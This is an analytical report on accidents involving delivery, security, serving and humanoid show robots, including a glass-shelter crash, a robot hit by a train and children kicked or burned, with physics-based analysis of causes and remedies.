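The robot's angle may have been the reason, because smooth glass also reflects ultrasound like a mirror. In *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025) carried a small drone towards a pane with objects behind it. The drone combined an ultrasonic sensor with a camera that measures depth by timing infrared light. Head-on, it detected the glass 80% of the time, against 66% without ultrasound. At an angle of 5 degrees, the rate was 41% with or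 without ultrasound. The researchers say that their fixed sensor becomes less reliable at an angle, though in the angled tests the objects were not always in a position to interfere. A robot that veered into a shelter could well have approached the glass at an angle.

Ultrasound also has a short range. The sensor that Hopkins and colleagues used reaches 5 metres. Serve's newest robots can travel at up to 11 miles per hour (4.9 metres per second), and at that speed a robot would need about 5 metres to stop, assuming the same illustrative reaction time and braking as for the Philadelphia robot. Serve has not published Nasir's speed.

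A third possibility is that the ultrasonic sensor detected the glass but the software discarded the reading. An ultrasonic echo gives only a rough direction, so *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) says that such sensors need cameras or laser scans to support them for reliable detection. This is sensible for most obstacles, but the camera and the lidar are both likely to miss clean glass, and software that follows the majority of sensors would then reject the one correct measurement.

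Serve could distinguish these explanations by checking the log for an ultrasonic echo from the pane in the last second before contact.

### What Serve changed

Serve began slowing its robots near bus shelters soon after the crash. It also told the Chicago Sun-Times that it had improved how its system interprets glass and was updating its software and next-generation hardware to make detection more reliable. It has not said what the new hardware is.

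| Change | What the robot gains | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing near shelters | Knowledge of where certain glass is | At shelters the robot knows about |
| New perception software | A better ability to recognise glass in its sensor data | At any pane that leaves a trace in the data |
| New hardware | Possibly, measurements that it did not have before | At any pane the new sensors can register |

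Only the software teaches the robot to detect glass, though new sensors could give it more data. The robot slows down where its map shows that glass is likely, so it would drive at full speed towards a glass door or shelter missing from the map. Serve Robotics also has to extend the map as it enters new areas. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reports that the company expanded to three neighbourhoods there in December 2026.

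Slowing down was still a good first fix because Serve could do it immediately and it makes short-range sensors more useful. At 1 metre per second, the robot in the example above stops in under 40 centimetres, so it can stop in time if an ultrasonic sensor detects the pane from 1 metre away. If the sensors miss the pane completely, the robot still hits it, but with less force. Marking each shelter as a solid wall on the map would prevent that, provided the robot's estimate of its own position is accurate to well under a metre.

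Perception software is harder to get right, because a program that marks more glass also tends to mark glass where there is none. Guo and colleagues built a program that outlines glass in a camera image, uses lidar to find the posts and frames around it, and maps a flat wall between them if the wall's angle matches the image. In tests over 2.1 kilometres of driving in nine places, it eventually mapped 85% of the glass, but only 71% while the robot was at least 5 metres away. Another program, MonoGlass3D, mapped 98% of the glass within 2 metres of the robot, compared with 89% for Guo's program. But at any moment MonoGlass3D also wrongly marked about 290 cubic metres of free space as blocked, compared with 15 for Guo's. On some of MonoGlass3D's maps, the robot's planned path became much shorter or disappeared.

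The program also took 0.73 seconds per image, and a robot moving at 5 miles per hour travels 1.6 metres in that time. Such software seems good enough to prevent most collisions with shelters, but not to replace the ultrasound or the map.

Coco gave its operators more training and told them never to drive through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks. The rule is right, but like the rule that told children to wait for the chess robot, it works only if people follow it every time. A remote operator also adds limited protection, because they see the shelter through the robot's cameras and the glass is just as hard to make out on a screen. Serve's robots can prevent a collision by overriding a supervisor's command, but only if they detect the obstacle.

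### The robot on the Miami tracks

At about 8 p.m. on Thursday 15 January 2026, Guillermo Dapelo was walking his dogs in Miami when he saw a Coco delivery robot on the railway. He said it had been stuck for about 15 minutes when a Brightline train hit it, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Brightline train crushes delivery robot stuck on tracks in Miami* (2026). An Uber Eats courier had called Coco to report its location, and the train arrived "within a matter of minutes", according to *Food delivery robot destroyed by train after stopping on tracks*. The impact scattered debris along the line, but the train was able to continue.

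Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) places the collision in Fort Lauderdale on the Friday. Both details are probably wrong, since Coco's statement refers to Miami and Dapelo's video dates from the Thursday.

In Fox Business' *Video captures train smashing into food delivery robot* (2026), Hansen blamed a "rare hardware failure" that occurred on the crossing and said the robot was not carrying an order. Coco does not appear to have said which part failed. A working wheel wedged in the gap beside a rail could also have kept the robot still for 15 minutes. But Hansen told People that Coco's robots crossed the same tracks several times a day, according to Briefly's *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive*. If wheels easily got stuck there, it would probably have happened before.

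### The route and the 15 minutes

Hansen mentioned the daily crossings as evidence of safety, but they also show how often Coco exposed its robots to trains. If a robot crosses 10 metres of railway on a 2-kilometre trip, and its hardware is equally likely to fail anywhere along the way, only one breakdown in 200 would happen on the tracks. So Coco may have been very unlucky, or its robots may break down more often than "rare" suggests and make the news only when a train is coming. The jolt of crossing the rails may also have helped cause the failure.

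Coco could have reduced the risk by sending robots over a bridge, or by serving each side of the railway with separate robots. It is not known whether this robot had another route, but it was not carrying an order, so a detour would not have delayed a delivery.

The case that slow help contributed is stronger. Coco says that people monitor its robots in real time, so someone should have noticed within seconds that the robot had stopped on a railway. Even a total loss of power would have shown up as a lost connection. Yet the only call for help on record came from a passing courier, and Coco has not said when its staff noticed or what they did. Futurism's *On the Rails* observes that the company evidently could not fix the problem in time. Even so, a call to the emergency number on the blue sign at railway crossings in the United States could have stopped the train.

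Train drivers need early warning of a robot on the track. A train travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared (both illustrative values) takes 30 seconds and 450 metres to stop. A driver who first sees a small robot in the headlights cannot stop in time, but 15 minutes would have been more than enough to telephone a warning.

### Why the two faults need different remedies

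The usual protection against a mechanical fault is a backup part. If a robot has two motors, either of which can move it alone, and each fails independently on one crossing in 10,000, both will fail on the same crossing once in 100 million. A second lidar of the same model would not have helped Nasir, because it would have missed the pane for the same reason as the first. Protecting against a perception failure requires a different kind of sensor, and software that acts on that sensor's detections even when the others detect nothing.

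A robot can also detect many of its own mechanical faults. If the motor is powered but a wheel does not turn, for example, the robot can call for help. When its perception fails, however, its data look normal until it hits something, so no alarm goes off and the protection has to be in place beforehand.

Stopping is a good response to an unseen wall, but not always to a failing part. Serve Robotics fits its robots with mechanical brakes that stop them completely if the power or the computer fails. This is right for a pavement, but on a railway the brakes would hold the robot in front of the train and make it harder for a bystander to push it clear. A robot that has to cross tracks should therefore test its motors and battery before it enters the crossing, keep enough reserve power to roll off, and have a brake release that a stranger can find.

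### Coding the cases

The West Town crash was a perception failure. Serve says the robot's three sensors did not detect the glass. Kashani's word "failed" could also mean that the sensors broke, but three separate breakdowns at once would be very unlikely. The clean glass and the lack of a rule for shelters contributed to the crash. Nobody has explained why the robot veered, though the turn would have been harmless if the space had been as empty as the sensors indicated. The evidence for a perception failure is strong because Serve admitted it in technical terms.

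In Old Town, the cause was operator error, because the operator's decision to drive through the shelter started the harmful movement. Dull light and the robot's failure to detect the glass contributed. The evidence is weak because it consists of an employer's account of a mistake by an unnamed employee.

The Miami collision is the clearest case of a mechanical fault so far. Coco's statement, the video and Dapelo's account are consistent, but the failed part is unnamed, so the evidence is of medium strength. The slow response contributed, and the route probably did too. The only recorded damage was to Coco's own robot. The case counts as an incident because the robot is property, but it would not count under a definition limited to harm to others.

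## Security and serving robots that collided with small children

Robots that patrol shopping centres or carry food through restaurants often come close to small children, who change direction without warning and rarely look where they are going. On 7 July 2016, a security robot and a 16-month-old boy, Harwin Cheng, collided at Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. His mother and the robot's maker agree that he fell but disagree about whether the robot then ran over his foot.

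### Two accounts of one fall

The robot was a K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope. The K5 is 5 feet tall, weighs 300 pounds (136 kilograms) and patrols either a pre-programmed route or an area with virtual boundaries, according to Popular Science's *Silicon Valley Security Guard Robot Injures Toddler*.

In The Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016), Harwin's mother, Tiffany Teng, said the robot knocked him face down and kept moving, rolling over his right foot. She screamed and pushed against it but could not hold it back, and her husband had to pull the boy away. An ambulance crew found no serious injury.

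Knightscope (2016) published its own report six days after the collision. According to the report, the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then "ran backwards directly into the front quarter of the machine", at which point the robot stopped and he fell. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, Knightscope vice president Stacy Stephens said instead that the robot had already stopped when the boy looked back at his parents and ran into it. The difference matters because a stationary robot cannot knock anyone down. The written report is less favourable to the company, so it is probably more reliable.

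The parents' and the company's accounts of the first contact differ less than readers might expect from the headlines. Gizmodo's *Mall Suspends Security Robot After It Clobbered a Toddler* reports that Teng had pointed out the approaching robot, but her son did not notice it and bumped into it. The two sides mainly disagree about what the robot did next.

### The alerts that did not go off

Knightscope's evidence is that the robot registered no vibration alert and that its motors did not show the fault an obstacle would cause. Stephens argued that the robot would have recorded these signs if it had run over someone.

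This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Knightscope accepts that the boy hit the robot and fell, yet neither alert registered that contact. They could also have missed the robot running over a small, soft foot. The company could have tested this cheaply by driving a K5 over a dummy foot, much as Stiftung Warentest does with mowers.

Teng's account also has a problem. If the robot had kept driving while an adult pushed against it, its motors would have worked much harder than usual, though perhaps not hard enough to fault. She may have been pushing against a robot that had already stopped, since a 136-kilogram robot with its brakes on is also very hard to move. The boy had a scraped leg and a bruise with minor swelling, which could have come from a nudge by the robot's lower edge just as easily as from a wheel.

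Both accounts could be mostly true, though this is conjecture. Knightscope says its robots typically travel at about 1 mile per hour. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the Philadelphia robot, a K5 at that speed needs about 12 centimetres to stop. If the boy fell right in front of it, the robot could have reached his foot while stopping.

The robot's video might settle the matter, but Knightscope seems only to have described it. Teng also suspected that the cameras had missed part of what happened. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) says that the company agreed its sensors had not registered an obstacle correctly. In its own report, Knightscope does not admit this and presents the absence of alerts as evidence in the robot's favour.

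Knightscope also said its robots had driven more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident, though that record would omit any bumps that nobody reported. The parents said a security guard had told them that the robot had hurt another child a few days earlier (Crowe, 2016, *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). Stephens had heard of no similar incident, and the guard's remark is too indirect to count as a separate case.

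The company's figure of nearly 30 sensors is also weak evidence of how well a K5 avoids toddlers. Crowe's list includes a laser range finder and radar, which can help with that, but also a microphone and air-quality sensors, which are for guarding the mall.

The cause is undetermined because the accounts conflict. In its defence, Knightscope said the robot detected the boy and steered around the path it expected him to take, but he turned back. If so, the robot misjudged where he would go. Stopping as soon as he ran towards it would have been safer, because it would not have had to predict his path. He might still have run into it, but it would not have been moving. The parents' account is more consistent with the robot failing to detect him, since it should not have rolled forward if it had detected a child at its base.

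The mall withdrew its K5s while it investigated, according to CBS News' *Robot cop at Calif. mall strikes child*. The mall's findings do not appear to be public.

### A divided loss in Chaozhou

In March 2024, a serving robot in Chaozhou, in southern China, knocked down a child under four who was running through a restaurant. The child was cut at the left eyebrow. 方 reports that the restaurant paid part of the medical costs and waived the bill for the meal, but could not agree with the family on compensation.

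The family sued for a little over 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. They argued that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection around the robot. The restaurant asked the court to dismiss the claim, saying its staff had repeatedly reminded the mother to look after the child and had gone with the family to get treatment.

The court found that the restaurant had not produced enough evidence that it had met its duty to keep customers safe. It also found that the child's guardian had been careless, and ordered the restaurant to bear half the loss.

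An even split seems reasonable. The guardian could have stopped the child from running. But the restaurant's defence partly weakens its own case, because staff who had noticed the child running and said so more than once could have paused the robot.

The judgment does not explain the collision, because a court can decide whether a restaurant took enough care without knowing whether the robot failed to detect the child, predicted that the child would turn away, or had bad brakes. Xie Zefen, the judge who handled the case, later advised restaurants to put up clear warnings, improve their robots' routes, inspect the machines regularly, train staff and tell customers where the robots run. Signs are less useful than better routes, because a three-year-old cannot read them. Better routes would help whatever the cause, since a robot that stays out of the main aisle comes near fewer children.

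Nobody seems to have published the robot's log or its maker's explanation, so the cause of this collision is undetermined as well.

### Why sensing height matters

The child's eyebrow would have been about 90 centimetres above the floor. The cut may have come from hitting the floor or the edge of a tray. A serving robot can be worse at detecting a head at that height than the legs below it.

Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department lists a fairly typical delivery robot for restaurants and shops that is 1.15 metres tall, weighs 50 kilograms, travels at up to 4 kilometres per hour, and navigates with a laser scanner and a camera. The simplest laser scanners sweep a single horizontal plane. If that plane is 20 centimetres above the floor, the scanner detects only the shins of a standing child. A child who stumbles forward or reaches out can have their head or a hand well in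 front of their shins, so the robot may measure a safe distance to the legs when its tray is about to hit the child's face.

On 28 September 2026, a patrol robot in Goyang, South Korea, similarly failed to recognise the lower part of a folding table as an obstacle and drove into it, breaking about 20 flowerpots, according to 김 (2026), in *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'*. A folding table has little under it except thin legs, so a low scan may return only a few points even though the tabletop blocks the way. This counts as a perception failure, but the evidence is weak because the explanation comes mainly from the police, who use the robot.

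A depth camera higher on the robot can cover the space that the laser misses, but it has a blind zone close to the robot. If the camera is at height H and can look down by at most an angle φ below the horizontal, it detects the top of a child of height h only from a distance of at least

d = (H − h) / tan φ

Suppose a robot's camera is 1 metre above the floor and can see up to 50 degrees below horizontal. The head of an 80-centimetre toddler leaves its view when the child is 17 centimetres away, and a crawling baby whose back is 40 centimetres high leaves it at 50 centimetres. These values are illustrative, because makers seldom advertise the heights at which their sensors work. Segway's *Features of Restaurant Service Robot*, for example, advertises obstacle avoidance through 360 degrees, which refers to directions around the robot, not heights.

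Several cameras at different heights can cover most of these gaps. A soft bumper at tray height would cushion a blow to the head if the other sensors failed to prevent one.

### The soup in Pocheon

On 14 November 2026, a serving robot carrying hot short-rib soup collided with a young boy in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea. The soup spilled onto his arm and caused second-degree burns. He needed two treatments within a week, and doctors want to monitor the burn for a year, according to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026).

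The restaurant's cameras recorded the collision, and the broadcaster JTBC later showed the footage, which has been described in slightly different ways. The Korea Daily writes that the boy was walking towards the robot, looked back, and kept walking without facing forward, which suggests that he walked into it. In *서빙 로봇에 부딪친 아이, 갈비탕에 화상*, 민 (2026) writes that the robot came steadily closer while the boy looked back, and that they collided just as he turned round to move on. This leaves open whether he was standing still as the robot drove up to him.

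The boy's guardian, whom the reports call Mr A, says the boy was not running or playing, and that an adult could have had the same accident. He argues that the robot should have had covers or guards against spills, and should have carried hot dishes lower. He is discussing compensation with the restaurant's insurer and pursuing a criminal complaint.

Some viewers replied online that the guardian should have watched the boy more closely. Others thought a family restaurant should expect children to bump into its robots and equip the robots accordingly.

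The argument about supervision is stronger for Chaozhou, where a child was running and staff had reportedly warned the mother. In Pocheon, the boy seems only to have looked over his shoulder. A guardian who held his hand would probably have prevented the accident, but few parents hold a child's hand for a whole meal, and nobody can stop a child from glancing back. Parents also rely partly on waiters to watch where they are going when they carry hot soup. A waiter who noticed that the boy was looking the other way could have stopped, called out or lifted the bowl. If a robot can only stop, parents have to do more to keep their children safe.

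### What braking does to a bowl of soup

When a robot brakes, the soup keeps moving forward and climbs the front of the bowl. If the robot slows down at a steady rate a, the surface tilts until the soup at the front wall has risen by

ra/g

where r is the radius of the bowl and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the braking starts suddenly, the soup overshoots and can rise to about twice that height.

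The table applies this to a bowl 18 centimetres across on a robot that takes 0.2 seconds to react. The braking rates are illustrative.

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Rise of the soup, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/h | Hard (3 m/s²) | 43 cm | 5.5 cm |
| 4 km/h | Gentle (0.5 m/s²) | 1.5 m | 0.9 cm |
| 2 km/h | Hard (3 m/s²) | 16 cm | 5.5 cm |
| 2 km/h | Gentle (0.5 m/s²) | 42 cm | 0.9 cm |

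If the soup is 2 centimetres below the rim, either hard stop can spill it when the robot is close to the child. At 3 metres per second squared, the bowl may also slide if there is little friction between it and the tray. Gentle braking keeps the soup in the bowl, but at full speed the robot then needs a metre and a half to stop, and a child stepping out from behind a chair is closer than that.

Driving slowly removes most of the conflict between stopping quickly and not spilling food. A robot that brakes gently at 2 kilometres per hour stops in about the same distance as one that brakes hard at 4, without spilling the soup. A restaurant could set a lower speed for hot dishes, or for times when children are around, though service would be slower.

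The Shenzhen company Pudu developed a shock-absorbing suspension for its serving robots, as well as navigation for dense crowds, according to 上海交通大学's *2024 年度广东省科学技术奖公示表* (2024), a notice of candidates for a provincial science prize. This kind of suspension helps keep food steady mainly over bumps in the floor, and does much less when the robot stops hard or a child bumps into it.

An open bowl of hot soup within a child's reach can cause a serious injury even if the robot is standing still. A bowl and its soup weighing 1 kilogram together, on a tray with a friction coefficient of 0.3, start to slide at a push of about 3 newtons. A boy who walks into the tray can easily push that hard with one arm.

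### Covers and lower shelves

Mr A's proposal to cover the food deals with this problem. A loose lid would contain the splash from a hard stop but fall off if the bowl tipped, so the lid should clip on. A raised rim around the tray would keep the bowl from sliding off.

A clip-on lid takes only a second or two to remove, which seems worthwhile to prevent burns, but covers conflict with a feature that robot makers advertise. Segway promotes trays that are open through 300 degrees, and UBTECH calls its open trays user-friendly. Diners can take their dishes from an open tray without opening a door.

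The case for lower shelves is more mixed. Soup from a shelf 40 centimetres above the floor is less likely to land on a standing boy's arm or face, and a low shelf sways less when the robot rocks. But a shelf at that height is level with a crawling baby's face, and a toddler can reach into it. Lower shelves are therefore better used with lids than in place of them.

### A correct stop and a distracted child

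A robot can stop as designed and still fail to prevent a collision, because the child may keep moving. Suppose the boy in Pocheon was walking at 0.8 metres per second and looked back for 1.5 seconds. He would have covered 1.2 metres without seeing what was ahead, so he would have walked into the soup even if the robot had followed a rule to stop 1 metre from any person.

The rule works with people who look ahead, because they slow down or step aside when they see the robot. A robot that drives up to a boy and stops at the usual distance relies on him to do the same. If he is looking the other way, the case counts as a misread situation under the coding rule for people, because the robot detected him and measured the distance correctly but predicted his behaviour wrongly.

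However, the stop alone does not show that the robot wrongly predicted his movement. If it would have stopped in the same place, with the soup uncovered, even after correctly predicting that he would keep walking, the cause was that its goal was incomplete.

A robot could estimate from its camera images which way a person is facing and leave more room for someone looking elsewhere. This would not prevent every collision, because a person may look away after the robot has come close, so lids would still be necessary.

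The cause of the Pocheon accident is undetermined. Neither description of the footage mentions whether the robot braked, and nobody has published its log. The robot may have failed to detect the boy, misjudged what he would do, or stopped correctly while carrying a dangerous load. The open bowl contributed in each case, since with a clipped lid the accident would probably have been only a bump.

If the footage clearly shows the robot stopping before the boy reached it, a perception failure is unlikely. If the robot kept a steady speed until they touched, it did not stop correctly, but only the log could show whether it had detected him.

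## Show robots that kicked or struck spectators

Humanoid robots that dance or do martial arts for a crowd often perform without using sensors to avoid people, whereas serving robots carry sensors meant to keep them away from diners. On 12 November 2025, a humanoid made by Unitree kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at the science museum in Xiangyang, a city in central China. She lost four milk teeth and needed three stitches.

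### The kick in Xiangyang

The girl was on a kindergarten trip to see the museum's robots perform. Her mother, Ms Wang, watched the security footage several times and described it in 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), the fullest report on the case. At about 10.15 a.m. the children were standing around the robot, which a staff member was controlling. It came closer, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun. Its foot hit the girl, who had not moved, on the left side of her upper lip, and she fell.

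The blow knocked out one of her front teeth and loosened another. Two more came out during later treatment because the blow had also damaged her gums. She lived mostly on liquid food for more than six months and had five laser treatments for the scar on her lip. Doctors cannot yet tell whether her adult teeth will grow in normally.

A museum manager, Ms Xiao, said the robot was still in training and rehearsal and was not giving a scheduled show. The operator worked full time at the museum for Anda Chuangzhan, the company that runs it under contract. Xiao said he misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly.

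The rehearsal claim may well be true. *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports that the museum announced the formal opening of its humanoid exhibit a month after the accident. But a rehearsal is a poor excuse, because an operator may not yet know how far the robot will move, and that is a good reason to keep children out of the room.

Wang said there was no barrier, no warning line and nobody assigned to watch the children. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications, his training records, the robot's logs and any investigation report, and received none. Wang also pointed to a September 2025 video in which the museum's director invited the public to dance with the robots. Xiao replied that those robots were rented and that the museum had bought this one later. Even if that is true, the director's invitation still encouraged visitors to come close.

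The two accounts hardly conflict, since the museum has not claimed that it had a barrier and Wang has not said the robot was broken. The dispute was mostly about money. The family put its past and future costs at more than 420,000 yuan, then asked for 150,000 (about $21,000). Anda Chuangzhan offered 20,000 on top of the medical bills and called it humanitarian aid, not compensation. By 27 August 2026, four days after 紫牛新闻 published its report, the parties had settled on undisclosed terms, so a court is now unlikely to order anyone to produce the logs.

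### From a recording to a moving leg

A tracker's reference motion usually begins as a recording of a person, which software fits to the robot's shorter limbs and different joints. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) trained trackers for Unitree's G1 on 11,151 converted motions, including dances and gestures. They trained 8,192 simulated copies of the robot at once, which took about 25 hours on a single graphics card.

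Training rewards the tracker for matching the position and speed of the reference and penalizes heavy footfalls, slipping feet, jerky commands and overextended joints, but the score does not account for people nearby.

At a show, the operator typically chooses a stored motion on a remote control. The tracker then keeps updating a target angle for each of the robot's 29 joints. In the main version that Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tested, the target is

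q_target = q_ref + αa

where q_ref is the joint angle in the reference, a is the tracker's correction for keeping balance, and α sets how large the corrections can be. A simpler controller turns the target into a torque τ, the twisting force at the joint:

τ = K_p(q_target − q) − K_d q̇

Here q is the actual angle, q̇ is how fast it is changing, and K_p and K_d are fixed settings. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second damps the movement.

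When a foot hits a child, the leg falls behind its target. In these equations, the gap between q_target and q then widens and the motor pushes harder, up to its limit. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman pushed their simulated robots at irregular intervals so that they would learn to keep going, and the real G1 also kept its balance when pushed. A robot needs this robustness on an uneven stage, but the same robustness helps it finish a kick that has hit somebody.

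*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses similar inputs for a tracker that performs cartwheels and jumping spins. It also describes a second controller that can steer the robot around obstacles while it moves in a human style. A humanoid can therefore take account of its surroundings, but it doesn't need to in order to dance, so whoever builds the show has to decide to add that ability.

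"Controlled by staff" can mean that an operator starts a stored routine, steers the robot with a joystick, or wears a motion-capture suit while the robot copies each movement. *Extreme-RGMT* (2026) demonstrates both stored and live motions on a G1, including a standing backflip. An operator in a suit could stop a kick halfway by stopping their own leg, but one who has started a stored routine may have no comparable way to interrupt it.

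In Xiangyang, the primary cause was operator error. The girl was standing still, so she was already within reach when the operator began the movement that hit her. This holds whether the two steps were part of the routine or he steered them himself. The evidence is of medium strength, because Wang's description of the footage fits the museum's explanation. The museum had an interest in blaming a contractor's employee, but Wang did not, and she also said a member of staff was in control. Contributing causes were the lack of a barrier and an attendant, the decision to let children into a rehearsal, and the robot's apparent inability to hold back a kick when someone was in front of it.

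### Children who came within reach

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a blue clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-western China. It was performing a martial-arts show with many children close by and no rigid barrier. The boy doubled over in pain but was not seriously hurt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* reports that the robot was probably a G1 and that the exact cause of the kick has not been established.

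His parents said that the robot was not autonomous and that staff were controlling it, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, part of the Russian state broadcaster. They also complained that the staff were indifferent and gave no help. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* reports a milder complaint from the mother, that staff were slow to respond. The parents later went to the police, according to TVB's *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

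Lim (2026) writes in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (The Asia Business Daily) that the boy leaned in close and the robot's foot hit him during a spinning kick. If he came within reach after the kick had begun, the cause was a scripted motion. The parents' statement is compatible with this, because someone has to start a scripted routine. But if the operator started each move separately and chose the kick while the boy was already leaning in, it was an operator error like the one in Xiangyang. The case counts as a scripted motion, but the evidence is weak because only Lim's account gives the order of events.

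A case from Linyi, in eastern China, is clearer. In March 2026, four humanoids were performing on a stage in a shopping mall. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back, but some children climbed over it to touch the robots. During a martial-arts sequence, one robot's leg hit a boy who had crossed the line. The cause was a scripted motion, and 胡 quotes the rental company's remark about this accident that its robot could not promptly break off a routine. The company had a reason to stress that the boy had crossed the cordon, but it also disclosed a weakness in its own robot. The evidence is still weak under the grading rules because the published account contains no mention of a video or log.

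In the same month, a dancing humanoid hit a child in the face with its arm at a mall in Shaanxi province and continued its routine, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). A scripted motion is again the best explanation, but the evidence is weak because the entry is AI-generated. The entry blames the robot's failure to detect the child, which assumes that the robot was trying to detect anyone. Lim mentions a G1 that hurt a child with its arm during a dance in March, but places it at a festival in Shanxi. This is probably the same accident, since the two provinces' names are nearly identical in English.

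### What a 100-newton kick means

Lim reports that a G1 kicks with a force of about 100 newtons, "comparable to the impact delivered by a 10-kilogram object". This is true of an object that isn't moving. The weight of 10 kilograms is

F = mg = 10 × 9.8 = 98 newtons

which is what a child feels when a one-year-old sibling sits on their stomach. An impact is another matter, because the force depends on the object's speed and on how far it travels while it stops. If a body of mass m arrives at speed v and stops within a distance d, the average force is

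F = mv² / 2d

A figure for an impact from "a 10-kilogram object" therefore means little without a speed.

The figure of 100 newtons may come from a confusion of units. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, repeats Futurism's figures for the G1, which weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and has joints that can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque. The force at the foot is the torque divided by the length of the leg, so 100 newton metres gives about 170 newtons for a leg of 0.6 metres, and that is only how hard the leg can push steadily against a wall.

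A kick also delivers the energy of the moving leg. If a 6-kilogram leg swings from the hip like a uniform rod, its effective mass at the foot is a third of the total, or 2 kilograms. With the foot moving at 4 metres per second, the leg carries 16 joules. These values are illustrative, since nobody has published measurements of either kick.

| What happens | Distance over which it stops | Average force |
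|---|---|---|
| A 10 kg object rests on the stomach | – | 98 N |
| A 10 kg object falls 30 cm onto the stomach | 5 cm | about 690 N |
| The foot hits the stomach | 5 cm | 320 N |
| The foot hits the lip and teeth | 1 cm | 1,600 N |

The child's body would recoil a little, which would reduce the last two figures, especially when the foot hits the head. Even so, 100 newtons seems too low for such a kick. A stomach gives way by several centimetres and a front tooth hardly at all, so the same kick can exert about five times as much force on the mouth as on the stomach. This may explain why the boy in Urumqi escaped serious injury while the girl in Xiangyang lost her teeth.

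Foam padding on the foot would help for the same reason. If the foam compressed by 2 centimetres, the foot would stop over 3 centimetres instead of 1, and the force on the mouth would fall to a third. Halving the speed of the kick would help even more, cutting the force to a quarter. The engineer Zhou Di told Hu that many shows do not reduce the robot's torque or range of movement, because that would spoil the effect.

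### Robots that walked or fell into the crowd

On 3 February 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall was performing in a shopping mall in Chengdu, in south-western China, when it left its set path and moved towards the spectators. It knocked down an elderly person in the front row, bruising the person's soft tissue, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). There was no barrier between the robot and the spectators. Witnesses in The Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said instead that the spectator ran into the robot while trying to get out of its way, and that both fell. In both accounts, the robot was approaching people it should have stayed away from.

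OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) calls this a malfunction but gives no evidence of a fault. A robot can drift off its path even when every part is working, if its tracker lacks a reliable estimate of its position. Liao and colleagues describe some drift as inevitable. Their tracker can correct for it using the robot's measured position, but they leave that measurement out when it is unreliable.

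When Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tested the main version of their tracker in simulation, with nobody pushing the robot, it was on average 20 centimetres from its reference position and its body was turned by 0.12 radians, or 7 degrees. If all of that rotation were an error in heading, a robot that walked 5 metres would end up 60 centimetres to one side. It could drift further during a long routine on a real floor.

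Drift doesn't fully fit the reports from Chengdu, because drift builds up gradually, while China Newsweek describes a sudden change of direction. The operator may have steered the robot the wrong way or started the routine with it facing the wrong way, in which case a few steps meant for the stage would lead into the front row. A faulty sensor is also possible. Nobody has published a log or named the maker, so the cause is undetermined.

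In about September 2026, a robot dancing in a mall in Hunan province walked towards the audience and toppled forward. A woman identified as Ms He, who was watching with her four-year-old daughter, shielded the girl and got a cut on the nose that doctors expect to scar. She told Beijing Daily (2026), in *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当*, that there was no rigid barrier and that no safety attendant stepped in. Her account does not explain why the robot fell, so the cause of this incident is also undetermined.

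In another case from early 2026, which The Online Citizen mentions briefly, a G1 lost its balance at a show, thrashed about on the ground and hit a man on the nose. The cause of the fall is not known. The robot probably thrashed because of how it was trained. In both training methods described above, an attempt ends when the robot falls or strays too far from the reference, so the tracker gets little or no practice at lying on the floor, and its commands there can be almost anything. To prevent this, the robot could cut the power to its limbs, or let them go slack, as soon as it detects that it has fallen.

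### "Lost control" and "attack"

The robot that kicked a child in Xiangyang was under very good control. It spun on one leg, kicked at the height the routine required and stayed upright after hitting her. The accident happened because she was standing in the path of its foot. 三立新聞網's *機器人失控！突「暴走飛踢」5歲女童斷4顆牙毀容* (2026), a Taiwanese report, describes the robot as losing control and going berserk with a flying kick. Headlines often describe these accidents as a loss of control, which is a reasonable description of a G1 thrashing on the floor but not of the Xiangyang kick.

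Saying that the robot lost control suggests the wrong remedy. A museum would then inspect the motors and software, and if it found nothing wrong, it might resume the same show. A fence would have protected the girl whether or not the motors were faulty, and so would a routine without kicks. The museum may have realised that leaving out kicks would help. In August 2026 its staff told Yangcheng Evening News that the Unitree robot generally dances and makes simple gestures.

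A humanoid robot at a hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked plates and chopsticks off a table, and staff had to restrain it (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*). According to an employee, somebody had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. The robot had moved too close to the table, so its arms reached the plates. Although the title describes this as losing control, the robot was doing the dance that someone had selected, in too little space. Ngo does not report any injury or breakage, so the event is not counted as an incident.

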